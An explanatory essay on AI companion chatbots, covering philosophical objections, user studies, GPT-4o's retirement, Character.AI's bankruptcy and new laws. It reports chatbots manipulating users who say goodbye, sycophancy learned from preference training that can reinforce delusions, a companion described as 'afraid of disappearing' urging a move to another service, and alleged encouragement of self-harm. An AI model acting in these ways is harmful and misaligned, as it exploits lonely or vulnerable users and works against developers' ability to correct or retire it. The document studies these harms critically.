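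Even if Rose isn't a friend, Rose isn't necessarily bad for Arthur. People can benefit from things that aren't friends, such as gardening. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says that chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us, but that many human friendships also fall short of the ideal and are still useful or fun. Chatbots can be good for us in the same way. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, finds that chatbots can create feelings of connection and opportunities for personal growth, although they can't do everything a human relationship does.

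Critics who say a chatbot isn't a friend need another premise to conclude that attachment to one is bad for a person. Helton (2026) argues in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* that the capacity for friendship, like the capacity for knowledge, is among the things that make human beings valuable, and that thwarting it is bad in itself. On this view, someone who relates to a chatbot as a friend is trying to use this capacity and can't succeed, much as someone who sincerely studies a pseudo-science is trying to gain knowledge and can't. The argument doesn't apply to someone who talks to a chatbot out of boredom or to practise conversation.

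In a comment under Helton's essay, Luke Roelofs objects that blocking a capacity isn't always bad. A stranger who keeps stepping in front of you on the pavement thwarts what you are trying to do, but nobody thwarts you if you tie your own legs together for a comedy act. Someone who knows that a chatbot isn't a friend, and treats it as one to feel less lonely, may be getting what they wanted. I would add that many people don't fit neatly into either description, because they know what the chatbot is and still hope for more from it.

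Helton also accepts that the benefits can outweigh this kind of badness for an isolated person. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't give Arthur much reason to stop talking to Rose.

### Is the comfort an illusion?

Another objection is that AI companions comfort people by deceiving them. As VandenHombergh describes it, companions act as if they care but don't, so befriending them seems to require deceit, and deceit is wrong. Critics disagree about whether the deceiver is the companion, its designers, the user or nobody. The harm to the user would be like the harm to a man who is happy only because he wrongly believes his wife loves him.

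In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, Kreitmair (2025) makes a related argument that patients want recognition from their doctors, which means the doctor freely chooses to treat them as people whose reasons matter. A chatbot can't give recognition because it has no choice about being pleasant. Kreitmair compares giving patients simulated empathy to giving a potted plant "a photo of a sunny lake". But the argument depends on what patients are entitled to expect from a clinic, and Arthur may not expect recognition from Rose. He also gets some benefit from the imitation, unlike the plant.

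The usual reply is that users know what they are talking to. The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of whether AI is conscious because its moderators find that it derails conversation. *My Boyfriend is AI* quotes a member who regularly asks a companion called Wren about the code behind its answers. "The transparency keeps me grounded," the member wrote, adding that it had only made their feelings stronger.

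Some people respond to a chatbot as if it had feelings, even though they know it has none. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (de Ruiter, 2026) draws on two interviews with each of 11 people who had a companion on Replika or ChatGPT. De Ruiter wanted to know whether they had "reactive attitudes" towards it, the philosopher Peter Strawson's term for emotions such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to another's good or ill will. Strawson contrasted these with the "objective attitude" we take towards something we merely manage or try to fix.

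The interviewees went back and forth between the two. Lisa, a student who considers ChatGPT a friend, felt guilty about ordering it to summarise articles. She reminded herself that "she really won't feel that bad", which leaves open that it might feel a little bad. Chloe coaxed her companion into an erotic conversation, woke up with a "moral hangover" and apologised to it. But Sabrina excused forgetfulness in her companion that she doesn't excuse in her husband, because she saw it as a programming constraint.

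De Ruiter considers whether this is make-believe, like caring about a character in a novel. That fits Tim, who found it "funny and sweet" when his companion promised to think about him always. It fits Chloe less well, because she apologised to her companion, and readers don't usually apologise to characters. De Ruiter suggests that some users experience the companion as a "quasi-other", the philosopher Don Ihde's term for a technology that seems to have a character of its own even to people who know it has no feelings.

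In *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships*, Shih (2026) uses Buddhist psychology to explain why knowing what an AI is may not be enough to correct a mistaken impression of it. In a classical example, someone mistakes a coil of rope for a snake until better light corrects the mistake. Shih asks whether the mistake would be as easy to correct if the rope could move and hiss. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, had to recharge it and update its software, yet about 700 Buddhist memorial services for these robots took place between 2015 and 2018. Shih acknowledges that the theory needs testing. People can also mourn something without believing it was alive, so the services don't show that the owners were deluded.

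People have many one-sided attachments that few people condemn. A widow may talk to her husband's photograph, and a reader may cry over Anna Karenina. Pets are a poor example, because a dog can be pleased to see its owner. One-sidedness alone isn't the problem, then, but an AI companion differs from the photograph and the novel. The husband once loved his wife, and Anna Karenina never speaks to the reader. An AI companion answers its user and may say that it loves them. The better objection is to that false claim, and it applies more to the companies that design companions than to the people who enjoy them.

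### Is loneliness a useful signal?

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, argued in *The New Yorker* in July 2025 that loneliness does people some good. He calls it "a little like a toothache of the soul" (summarised in Pereira, 2025, *In the News*). It hurts, but it can push us to text a friend, go on a date, control our moods and take a real interest in other people. If AI companions numb the pain, we may stop doing these things.

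The experiments give some reason to doubt that companions relieve loneliness enough for this to happen. The relief was mostly brief, and in the first two weeks of the three-week Replika trial, people using the app wanted company more than those playing word games did. But brief relief could still matter if it comes at the wrong moment. If Maya's AI boyfriend cheers her up at seven o'clock, when a friend is asking whether she is coming out, she may stay home, even if she feels lonely again by midnight.

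Bloom also recognises that pain is a useful signal only if you can act on it. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he imagines an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, however often they repeated themselves, and Bloom asks, "What could be better?" A daily visitor would be better, but the person in his example has none.

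Arthur is in much the same position. His loneliness is a signal to go out and meet people, which he can't do. He could still telephone someone, though, and loneliness might prompt him to ask his doctor about a befriending service, so the signal may be of some use to him. But it would be hard to justify leaving him in pain every evening in the hope that he makes the call.

Bloom's claim that loneliness improves people is harder to assess. Loneliness may make one person a better listener and another bitter, and someone who has faced repeated rejection may already have learned all they can from being lonely.

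### Does an agreeable partner make people worse at relationships?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has long worried that people are coming to expect more from technology and less from each other. Tiberius has a similar worry about chatbots. Human friends disagree with us and get upset, and we learn to cope with this through practice. A flattering chatbot that you can turn off whenever you like "does not prepare you for friendship with people". Tiberius is most concerned about the young, who are still learning. Bloom likewise thinks we benefit from people who challenge us and don't want to hear every story we tell. A YouTube commenter quoted by Shekhar and Mabaso feared that human friends could never compete because "the bot will always be superior".

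Some users seem to enjoy having nobody else to consider. Sabrina likes having "everything on my terms", and another of de Ruiter's interviewees, Adele, once reminded her companion, "You're here to make me happy". A woman on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI compared choosing AI over men to choosing filet mignon over "a wrinkled gas station hotdog". It would be worrying if they brought these attitudes to their human relationships, but the quotations don't show that they do. Nor do they show that AI caused the attitudes, since the woman on Reddit, for example, may have formed her opinion of men from dating them.

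AI companions aren't always agreeable. One user, Chloe, argued with hers and refused to use the button that would have replaced a hurtful answer, because she felt she was speaking to someone. Another user couldn't stop crying after her AI husband rejected her. People also don't necessarily treat everyone the way they treat their most agreeable companion. Many people live with an adoring dog and still compromise with their spouse.

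Some users say a companion has helped them with other people. A forum member with borderline personality disorder finds human conversation exhausting because she is always looking for signs of rejection.

One user writes in a post that talking to an AI companion called Solin is restful and leaves them more energy for human friends. "Solin isn't my life, and I could technically live without him," the user writes.

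Shih cites research that links heavy reliance on AI companions to weaker social skills, but notes that the research doesn't show which causes which. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to measure how people handle disagreements before they start using a companion and again a year or two later.

### What can users' own accounts prove?

*My Boyfriend is AI* analysed 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts, written between December 2024 and August 2025. A language model classified 25.4% of the posts as describing a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as describing a clear net harm. Most posts didn't address the question. Among those that did, about 83% described a benefit and 10% a harm.

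These figures are shares of posts, not of users. Gizmodo reports that 6.5% of members set out to find an AI partner, but that is a share of all posts, most of which don't mention how the relationship began. Among those that do, about 39% describe a deliberate start. The researchers write that 72% of users are single, but this figure counts everyone who didn't mention a partner as single.

These posts, like other public posts by users, probably make companions look better than they are, particularly since the researchers could collect only the top-ranked ones. Even so, 9.5% of posts described emotional dependency or addiction, and 4.3% described avoiding real relationships, although a second model's labels agreed only moderately with the first's. One person felt ashamed and empty, partly because "I really couldn't hug this person".

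De Ruiter's interviews reveal more about what such feelings are like, but all 11 participants considered their companion important, so people who had found one disappointing couldn't take part. De Ruiter doesn't claim that the participants represent users in general. Some of the interpretation is also questionable. For example, De Ruiter treats Tim's switch from "it" to "her" as a sign that he had begun to relate to the companion as someone, but people also call ships "she" without relating to them that way.

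Testimony is good evidence of how a relationship feels and what people believe about it. Critics need a reason to doubt users who say they know their companion is software. Guilt like Lisa's is a reason to think the matter is complicated, but not a reason to think she is lying. But users can't easily tell how their lives would have gone without the companion, so someone who credits it with their recovery might have recovered anyway. Users' reports that a chatbot seems to care about them also don't establish that it does.

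### What makes a life go well?

How much this matters depends partly on what is good for a person. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory. Hedonists think only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter. Desire theorists think your life goes well when you get what you want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for you whether or not you enjoy or want them.

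A hedonist has no objection to one-sided love or false beliefs as such. If Rose makes Arthur's evenings more pleasant and has no bad effects later, Rose is good for him. Many people find this too simple. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank, and suggested that most of us wouldn't plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them.

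For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what Arthur wants. He gets what he wants if that is a pleasant conversation before bed, but not if he wants someone to love him, however convincing Rose is. Ambivalent users are difficult for this theory because they may want both.

An objective-list theorist can say that Arthur lacks friendship even if he is perfectly content. Helton's argument needs something like this view, since it assumes that the capacity for friendship is valuable even in people who don't value it. But most lists also include pleasure, so the theorist can still think Arthur is better off with Rose than without her.

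The arguments about loneliness as a signal and lost social skills don't depend on which theory of well-being is right. If an AI companion leads someone to lose their friends, that person will usually have less pleasure over a lifetime, fewer satisfied desires and less friendship. But the arguments only work if companions have these effects, and the evidence for that is thin.

### The widower and the student

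*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) judges harm by comparing a companion with realistic alternatives, which may be no companion or one with a different design. Arthur's realistic alternative to Rose is probably television. He has no friendships for Rose to displace and few chances to use the social skills he might lose. His attachment can therefore be acceptable under all three theories, as long as he understands what Rose is. If he developed dementia and began waiting for Rose to visit, he would be deceived about something that matters to him, and the waiting might distress him. Weekly phone calls from someone would be better for him than television, but he could have the calls and keep Rose.

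Maya has more to lose. She may enjoy her evenings more than she used to, and she is getting what she wants for now. But friends eventually stop inviting someone who always says no. If the companion is why she says no, all three theories give her reason to worry. A hedonist would also consider the years after this term, when she might miss her friends, and a desire theorist would ask whether she also wants friends at 30.

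But it matters why she stopped seeing them. Perhaps they were unkind to her, or perhaps she became depressed in the autumn and would have stayed in anyway. In either case, taking away the companion could leave her with nobody to talk to and do nothing about the cause. A differently designed companion might also be better for her than none. If it encouraged her to accept the next invitation and didn't try to keep her talking when it was time to leave, she might keep both the boyfriend and her friends.

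## Do companies exploit attachment, and what do they owe attached users?

Even if Arthur and Maya do nothing wrong by becoming attached to their companions, the companies selling the companions may be wronging them. A company that charges a monthly fee loses money when a customer leaves, and people find it hard to leave something they love. Critics call profiting from this attachment exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. A person can be exploited and still benefit. For example, a plumber who charges £3,000 to stop a flood at midnight exploits the householder, even though he saves the kitchen. So a company may exploit its users even if its companions comfort them.

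### The "cruel companionship" argument

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps can produce what the literary theorist Lauren Berlant called "cruel optimism", the pursuit of something that promises happiness but stands in its way. A lonely man downloads an app, feels better and relies on it more, which makes him more valuable to the company as a source of fees and data. The company can therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.

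They describe three ways this can happen. The app rewards people for confiding in it, until they need its affirmation to manage their moods. The company holds all the power, because it can change a companion's personality or add new charges without asking, while only the user can get hurt. And the companion may replace human relationships, so people lose the skills those relationships require.

The claim about human relationships is the weakest, since there is little evidence so far that companions displace friends or erode social skills. Muldoon and Parke offer a theory of this effect but don't measure it, and they accept that not every user is affected. Their claim about power is much stronger because it would hold even if every user were happy.

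Luka, which makes Replika, has aimed advertisements at lonely men and at people who experienced childhood trauma. A study of Google Play reviews found about 800 complaints that Replika characters had brought up sex uninvited. Some reviewers said the characters ignored requests to stop. Many apps charge extra for romantic or sexual content, so unprompted flirting may also serve to advertise paid features.

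The strength of the incentive depends on how the company makes money. A company that charges a flat subscription wants people to stay subscribed, but each extra hour of chat raises its computing costs. If it sells advertising, each extra hour brings in revenue. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by Ark Invest, an investment firm, that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media.

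### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The best evidence of manipulation comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They tested six popular apps by holding four short exchanges with a chatbot and then sending a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply tried to manipulate the user into staying.

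| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The usually cited average rate of manipulative replies, 37.4%, excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the manipulative replies described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm. Apps with advertising didn't consistently have higher rates, since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate apart from Flourish.

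The working paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations. In three sets of real conversations, only 11% to 23% included a farewell, although people who chatted for longer were more likely to say goodbye.

The audit doesn't show that anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions or from how the companies trained their models. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character such as a jealous vampire may be clingy because somebody wrote him that way. That explanation is less convincing for Replika, which offers a single companion and markets it as caring. A Replika spokesperson said that its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks, according to WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to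 Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study.

To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's claim that manipulation can increase engagement "up to 14×" therefore amounts to three or four messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

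These participants had only just started using the chatbot. Someone who has loved a companion for a year might find such a plea much harder to ignore, or might have learned not to take it seriously.

### How a chatbot can learn to flatter

Sycophancy can keep people attached without anyone planning it. Companies commonly train chatbots partly by adjusting them to produce more of the kinds of answers people prefer in paired comparisons or mark with a thumbs-up. Suppose a man complains that his brother is selfish for refusing him a loan. One answer takes his side and the other asks how his brother sees it. If people prefer the first kind of answer even 55% of the time, training on thousands of such choices will push the model towards taking the user's side.

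OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025 because it was too flattering and agreeable, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. But users don't always want flattery. Some people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* said that disagreements with their companion had made the relationship feel more real. A company might train its chatbot differently if it asked users after three months whether the chatbot had been good for them, instead of counting thumbs-ups after every reply.

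A company that accidentally builds an AI companion that flatters users has made a mistake, but hasn't necessarily exploited anyone. The charge of exploitation is much more plausible if the company discovers the flattery and leaves it in place because people stay longer.

### Don't companies lose from harming their users?

De Freitas and colleagues found only partial support for a possible defence of the industry, that a company will lose customers it hurts. They showed 1,137 people a goodbye on an invented app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people talking longest. The risk of losing customers would therefore discourage the crude tactic but not the subtle one. Lawsuits and bad publicity may still deter companies, but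 only from harm that people notice.

Defenders can also point out that many businesses profit from affection. Vets earn more because people love their dogs, and football clubs sell overpriced shirts to devoted fans. Few people would call a vet exploitative for that. But a vet would be exploiting you if they said your dog would feel abandoned unless you bought the expensive treatment, and a companion app can make a similar appeal in the companion's own voice. So profiting from attachment isn't wrong in itself, but it becomes wrong when a company uses the attachment to get people to do things they would otherwise refuse. Flourish's results suggest that a company can sell companionship without doing this.

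### Replika removes erotic role-play

In early 2023 Luka briefly removed erotic role-play from Replika. According to Muldoon and Parke, some users were so upset that Reddit forum moderators posted suicide prevention information. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study in which users treated the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. The researchers saw a conflict between users' autonomy and the company's control.

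Replika therefore upset some people by making sexual advances and others when it stopped. An adults-only setting for sexual content, off by default, might have satisfied both groups, but it wouldn't have dealt with the objection to charging for intimacy.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, twice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. After protests it restored the older model within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

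Lai analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not having had "a chance to say goodbye". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how committed protesters felt rather than how most users reacted. Outside the English posts, *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning".

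Many protesters were angry about how OpenAI had made the decision as well as about losing the model. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. Only about 1% asked for compensation or another remedy for their loss. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it identified the demands, so these shares are approximate.

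Some outsiders were unsympathetic. A member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, meaning it did not reliably behave as it should, and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considered the attachment itself a safety problem, because people who bond with a model may oppose its retirement. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring every objection. One of Lai's protesters had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning, and losing any software that way would be a fair complaint.

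*Large Language Lovers* drew on interviews with 13 people who had AI companions, a survey of 43 people and posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Participants found companies' changes more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. One said new safety restrictions had "lobotomized" a companion. Others preferred GPT-5, including one who said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

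These changes rarely ended the relationships. People saved their conversations, used code words to avoid triggering restrictions, and copied their companions' instructions and memories to rival services. One man accepted that his companion "would be a little bit different" after the move. Several said their companion had encouraged the transfer, and one said theirs was "afraid of disappearing". Such a plea is as emotionally loaded as any in the goodbye audit, but it sent a customer to a competitor, so a chatbot's emotional pressure doesn't always benefit the company that runs it.

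### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The main dispute has been over what happens to users' private chats. Attorneys general from 39 states and Washington, DC, set nine conditions for handling users' data, but the draft sale contract included none of them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

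On 16 November a company called Smirks and Pangs agreed to buy the platform for $10 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' further consent. Hong (2026) writes in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, which was formed only a day before it bid.

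Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the plan, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their objections. The sale would cover chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Yet the company had stated in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information". Maryland's attorney general said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

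Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million, partly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives a lower price for the platform because it counts only the cash. Character.AI says that user data will move to the new owner, except the accounts and data of under-18s. That would meet much of the attorneys general's objection, but adults' chats would still be part of the sale. According to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026), a hearing on 7 and 8 December is due to decide whether the deals go ahead.

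### The lawsuits over young users' deaths

Families have sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. The mother of the 14-year-old boy in the *60 Minutes* report sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed, without deciding whether her claims were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement does not establish whether a chatbot caused a death.

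In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had a strong reason to change or retire the model that the #keep4o protesters wanted to save.

### Notice, export, privacy or just honesty?

Companies could give users notice before they change or end a companion, so that people can save their conversations, say goodbye and arrange other support. Notice doesn't prevent grief. OpenAI gave about two weeks' warning of a retirement in 2026, and Wu found that protests peaked around the retirement. But the warning gave people time they hadn't had the previous August. A company that discovers its chatbot is encouraging self-harm shouldn't wait two weeks to fix it, so a sensible rule would require notice of planned retirements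 and allow urgent safety fixes, provided that the company explains them promptly.

A right to export a companion would weaken the company's hold over attached users, because they could leave without losing everything. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new one. Giving users an archive of their own chats would cost companies little, and it is hard to see a good reason to refuse. But if Rui depends on GPT-4o, an archive wouldn't bring him back. To preserve him, OpenAI would have to keep the model running or release it for others to run, with any dangerous flaws intact. Users might also move their companions to less safe services. Some participants in *Large Language Lovers* praised Grok, a rival chatbot, for being less restricted.

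The strongest case is for limiting the use of intimate data. People told Character.AI things they would tell nobody else, under a policy against selling that information, and they had no say in who would buy the company. The main objection is that limits lower the sale price, leaving less money for the bankrupt company's creditors. A complete ban on transferring chats could also hurt attached users, since their companions might forget them. The new owner could instead ask each adult whether to transfer their chats, and delete the chats of anyone who doesn't reply. Creditors would recover somewhat less, but being owed money doesn't entitle them to users' private conversations.

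On the least demanding view, companies owe users only honesty. Adults choose these products, pubs close and television series end without their customers' or viewers' consent, and a company that had to maintain every companion forever might never offer one. This is a good argument against a duty to keep GPT-4o running indefinitely. But professionals who invite people to depend on them usually owe more than honesty. A therapist who retires should help patients find someone else, even if she never promised to work forever. Companies that advertise a companion "who cares" have invited similar trust. OpenAI sold ChatGPT mainly as a general tool, so it may have owed attached users less at first, but after August 2025 it could hardly claim not to know about them.

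Honesty alone would also require more than it seems to. It would bar a company from promising not to sell personal information and then auctioning it, and from letting a companion tell a lonely customer "I exist solely for you" when the company can switch the companion off or sell it.

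## Should reliance on AI companions be discouraged or accommodated?

Users can come to rely too heavily on an AI companion even if the company selling it never lies to them, so honesty alone doesn't resolve what to do about reliance. Discouraging reliance means trying to reduce it through law, design or social norms, while accommodating it means accepting it and making it safer. The same law can do both, for example by requiring a daily time limit to discourage reliance and requiring chatbots to give suicidal users a helpline number to make it safer.

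### From prohibition to support

None of the laws described below bans AI companions for adults, and the campaign for prohibition is mainly about children. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) backs a New York bill, since signed, against chatbot features that "simulate companionship" for under-18s. The premise is that a chatbot posing as a child's friend is unsafe even if it never says anything dangerous. The strongest objection is that a child with nobody else to talk to, such as a bullied 15-year-old, would lose a confidant and still have no friend.

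Others would allow AI companions but discourage heavy reliance. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders that the user is talking to an AI system with clear limits, and for chatbots to direct people to human support when they mention self-harm or show signs of psychosis. These measures make sense if people can slide into dependence or delusion without noticing. But everyone would get the reminders, including people who already understand what they are talking to and have no human alternative. Social disapproval is another way to discourage reliance, though there is little sign that it makes attached users give up their companions.

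A third group accepts that people will use chatbots and concentrates on specific harms. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age verification as ineffective, and warns against cutting children off from useful tools. This approach is limited because some harms are hard to document. There are transcripts when a suicide follows months of chatting, but very little evidence when a girl gradually stops making friends.

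Some people would support AI companionship. Danaher defends friendship with machines on philosophical grounds, and Bloom would welcome a chatbot for someone with dementia whom nobody visits. China's government encourages companies to develop companionship services for elderly people, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Supporters assume that an AI companion is sometimes the best option a person realistically has. The main objection is that a government that accepts this can stop looking for a better option. There is a similar worry that cheap chatbots will entrench second-class care.

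### Freedom, protection and other people

The main argument for leaving adults alone is that their affections are their own business. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. On that view, Arthur, the housebound widower, may spend his evenings with Rose, and Maya, the student, may turn down invitations so she can be with her AI boyfriend, even if she is making a mistake.

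Respect for free choice is compatible with some regulation, though. A company interferes with Maya's choice when it hides what it does with her secrets or when its companion pleads with her not to log off. Someone who cares about her freedom can therefore support a ban on manipulative replies to goodbyes and still oppose a limit on how long she may chat.

Protecting people from their own choices is easier to justify when they can't judge the risk. Young children, people with advanced dementia and people in a psychotic episode may not understand what they are talking to. Lonely or depressed adults can usually still decide whom to confide in, though a depressed woman, for example, may underestimate how glad her sister would be to hear from her. Regulators who treated every lonely adult as incompetent would be showing the contempt that many users already fear.

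Reliance can affect other people too. A father who chats with his companion through dinner isn't listening to his children, and if enough people stay home with their companions, those who want company will find fewer people to meet. The evidence that companions displace human contact is weak so far. Even if it were stronger, adults would still be free to neglect their friends in other ways, such as by working every weekend. Friends may complain, but few people would want a law against it. Parents owe their children more, whether the distraction is a companion or a video game.

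### How the answer changes with the person

Restrictions are easiest to defend for children. They are still learning how friendship works, adults already make many decisions for them, and a 13-year-old who is denied a simulated boyfriend loses little, because she can have one later. These reasons are a better argument for banning romantic or clingy chatbot behavior than for banning all talk about feelings, because a child with hostile parents may have nowhere else to ask for help.

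Maya is an adult with friends, so it is mainly up to her friends to tell her they miss her. An app could help by nudging her back towards them, but not if they were unkind to her. That is a reason not to make such nudges compulsory.

Discouraging Arthur from relying on Rose would achieve little unless somebody offered him something better. Accommodating his reliance would mean warning him before Rose changes, protecting what he has told her, and arranging the weekly phone calls he could have in addition to talking to her.

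Someone in a mental health crisis needs help from a person quickly. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, describes feedback loops between users' own biases and the tendencies of chatbots. For example, a man who suspects his neighbours of spying might tell a sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with him. He becomes more certain and returns with more evidence, and it agrees again. A chatbot shouldn't reinforce such beliefs, but ending the conversation abruptly could leave a suicidal person alone. It would be safer for the chatbot to keep talking while putting them in touch with someone who can help.

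Companies can't easily tell these people apart. Arthur and Maya might both chat from seven until nine every evening, and their usage wouldn't show that only one of them has friends waiting. Lawmakers have mostly relied on cruder signals, such as age, hours of use and mentions of suicide.

### What the main laws require

| Law | Discourages reliance | Makes reliance safer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (signed October 2025) | Break reminders every three hours, for known minors only | Plan for responding to suicidal users |
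| California, SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027, under-18s) | Time limits, no simulated romance, no encouraging emotional reliance | Crisis referrals, risk assessments, independent audits |
| New York (since November 2025, all ages) | "Not human" notices daily and in chats of over three hours | Referral of suicidal users to crisis services |
| New York (from January 2027, under-18s) | No simulated companionship, no flattery | No promotion of self-harm |
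| China (since July 2026, all ages) | No inducing dependence, reminders every two hours, no virtual partners for minors | Call to an emergency contact in a crisis, notice before a service closes |

### California

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), California's first companion chatbot law, covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. The law therefore probably covers ChatGPT, regardless of what OpenAI built it for.

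California's law accommodates reliance by adults. A company has to tell them that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. It must also have a plan for responding when they express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to remind adults every three hours that the chatbot was artificial. According to a legislative analysis, amendments limited those reminders to users the company knows are minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters.

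SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is much stricter but applies mainly to children. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it too.

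The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, but doesn't forbid the child from relying on the chatbot. A 15-year-old could still tell ChatGPT about an awful day at school, but ChatGPT shouldn't reply that she can always come to it instead of her friends. Companies must also try to prevent romantic talk, excessive flattery, and any suggestion that a child should skip a break or spend money to keep the relationship going.

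By default, children will be limited to an hour per session and two hours a day with a company's chatbots. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these limits. The rule is therefore strictest for children whose parents aren't involved, and these children may be more likely than others to have nobody at home to talk to.

The law could also affect adults, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone most of the same protections. Until the company knows that Arthur isn't a child, Rose might stop talking to him after an hour.

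When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text requires a company to do at least one of two things: notify a parent with a linked account, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm, or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text lets them use the helpline instead. That option could matter a great deal to a gay teenager with hostile parents.

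SB 1119 also deletes the older law's requirement to remind users known to be minors to take breaks. The deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but the new duties towards children don't begin until 1 July 2027. Unless another provision delays the deletion, California will require no break reminders for the first half of 2027.

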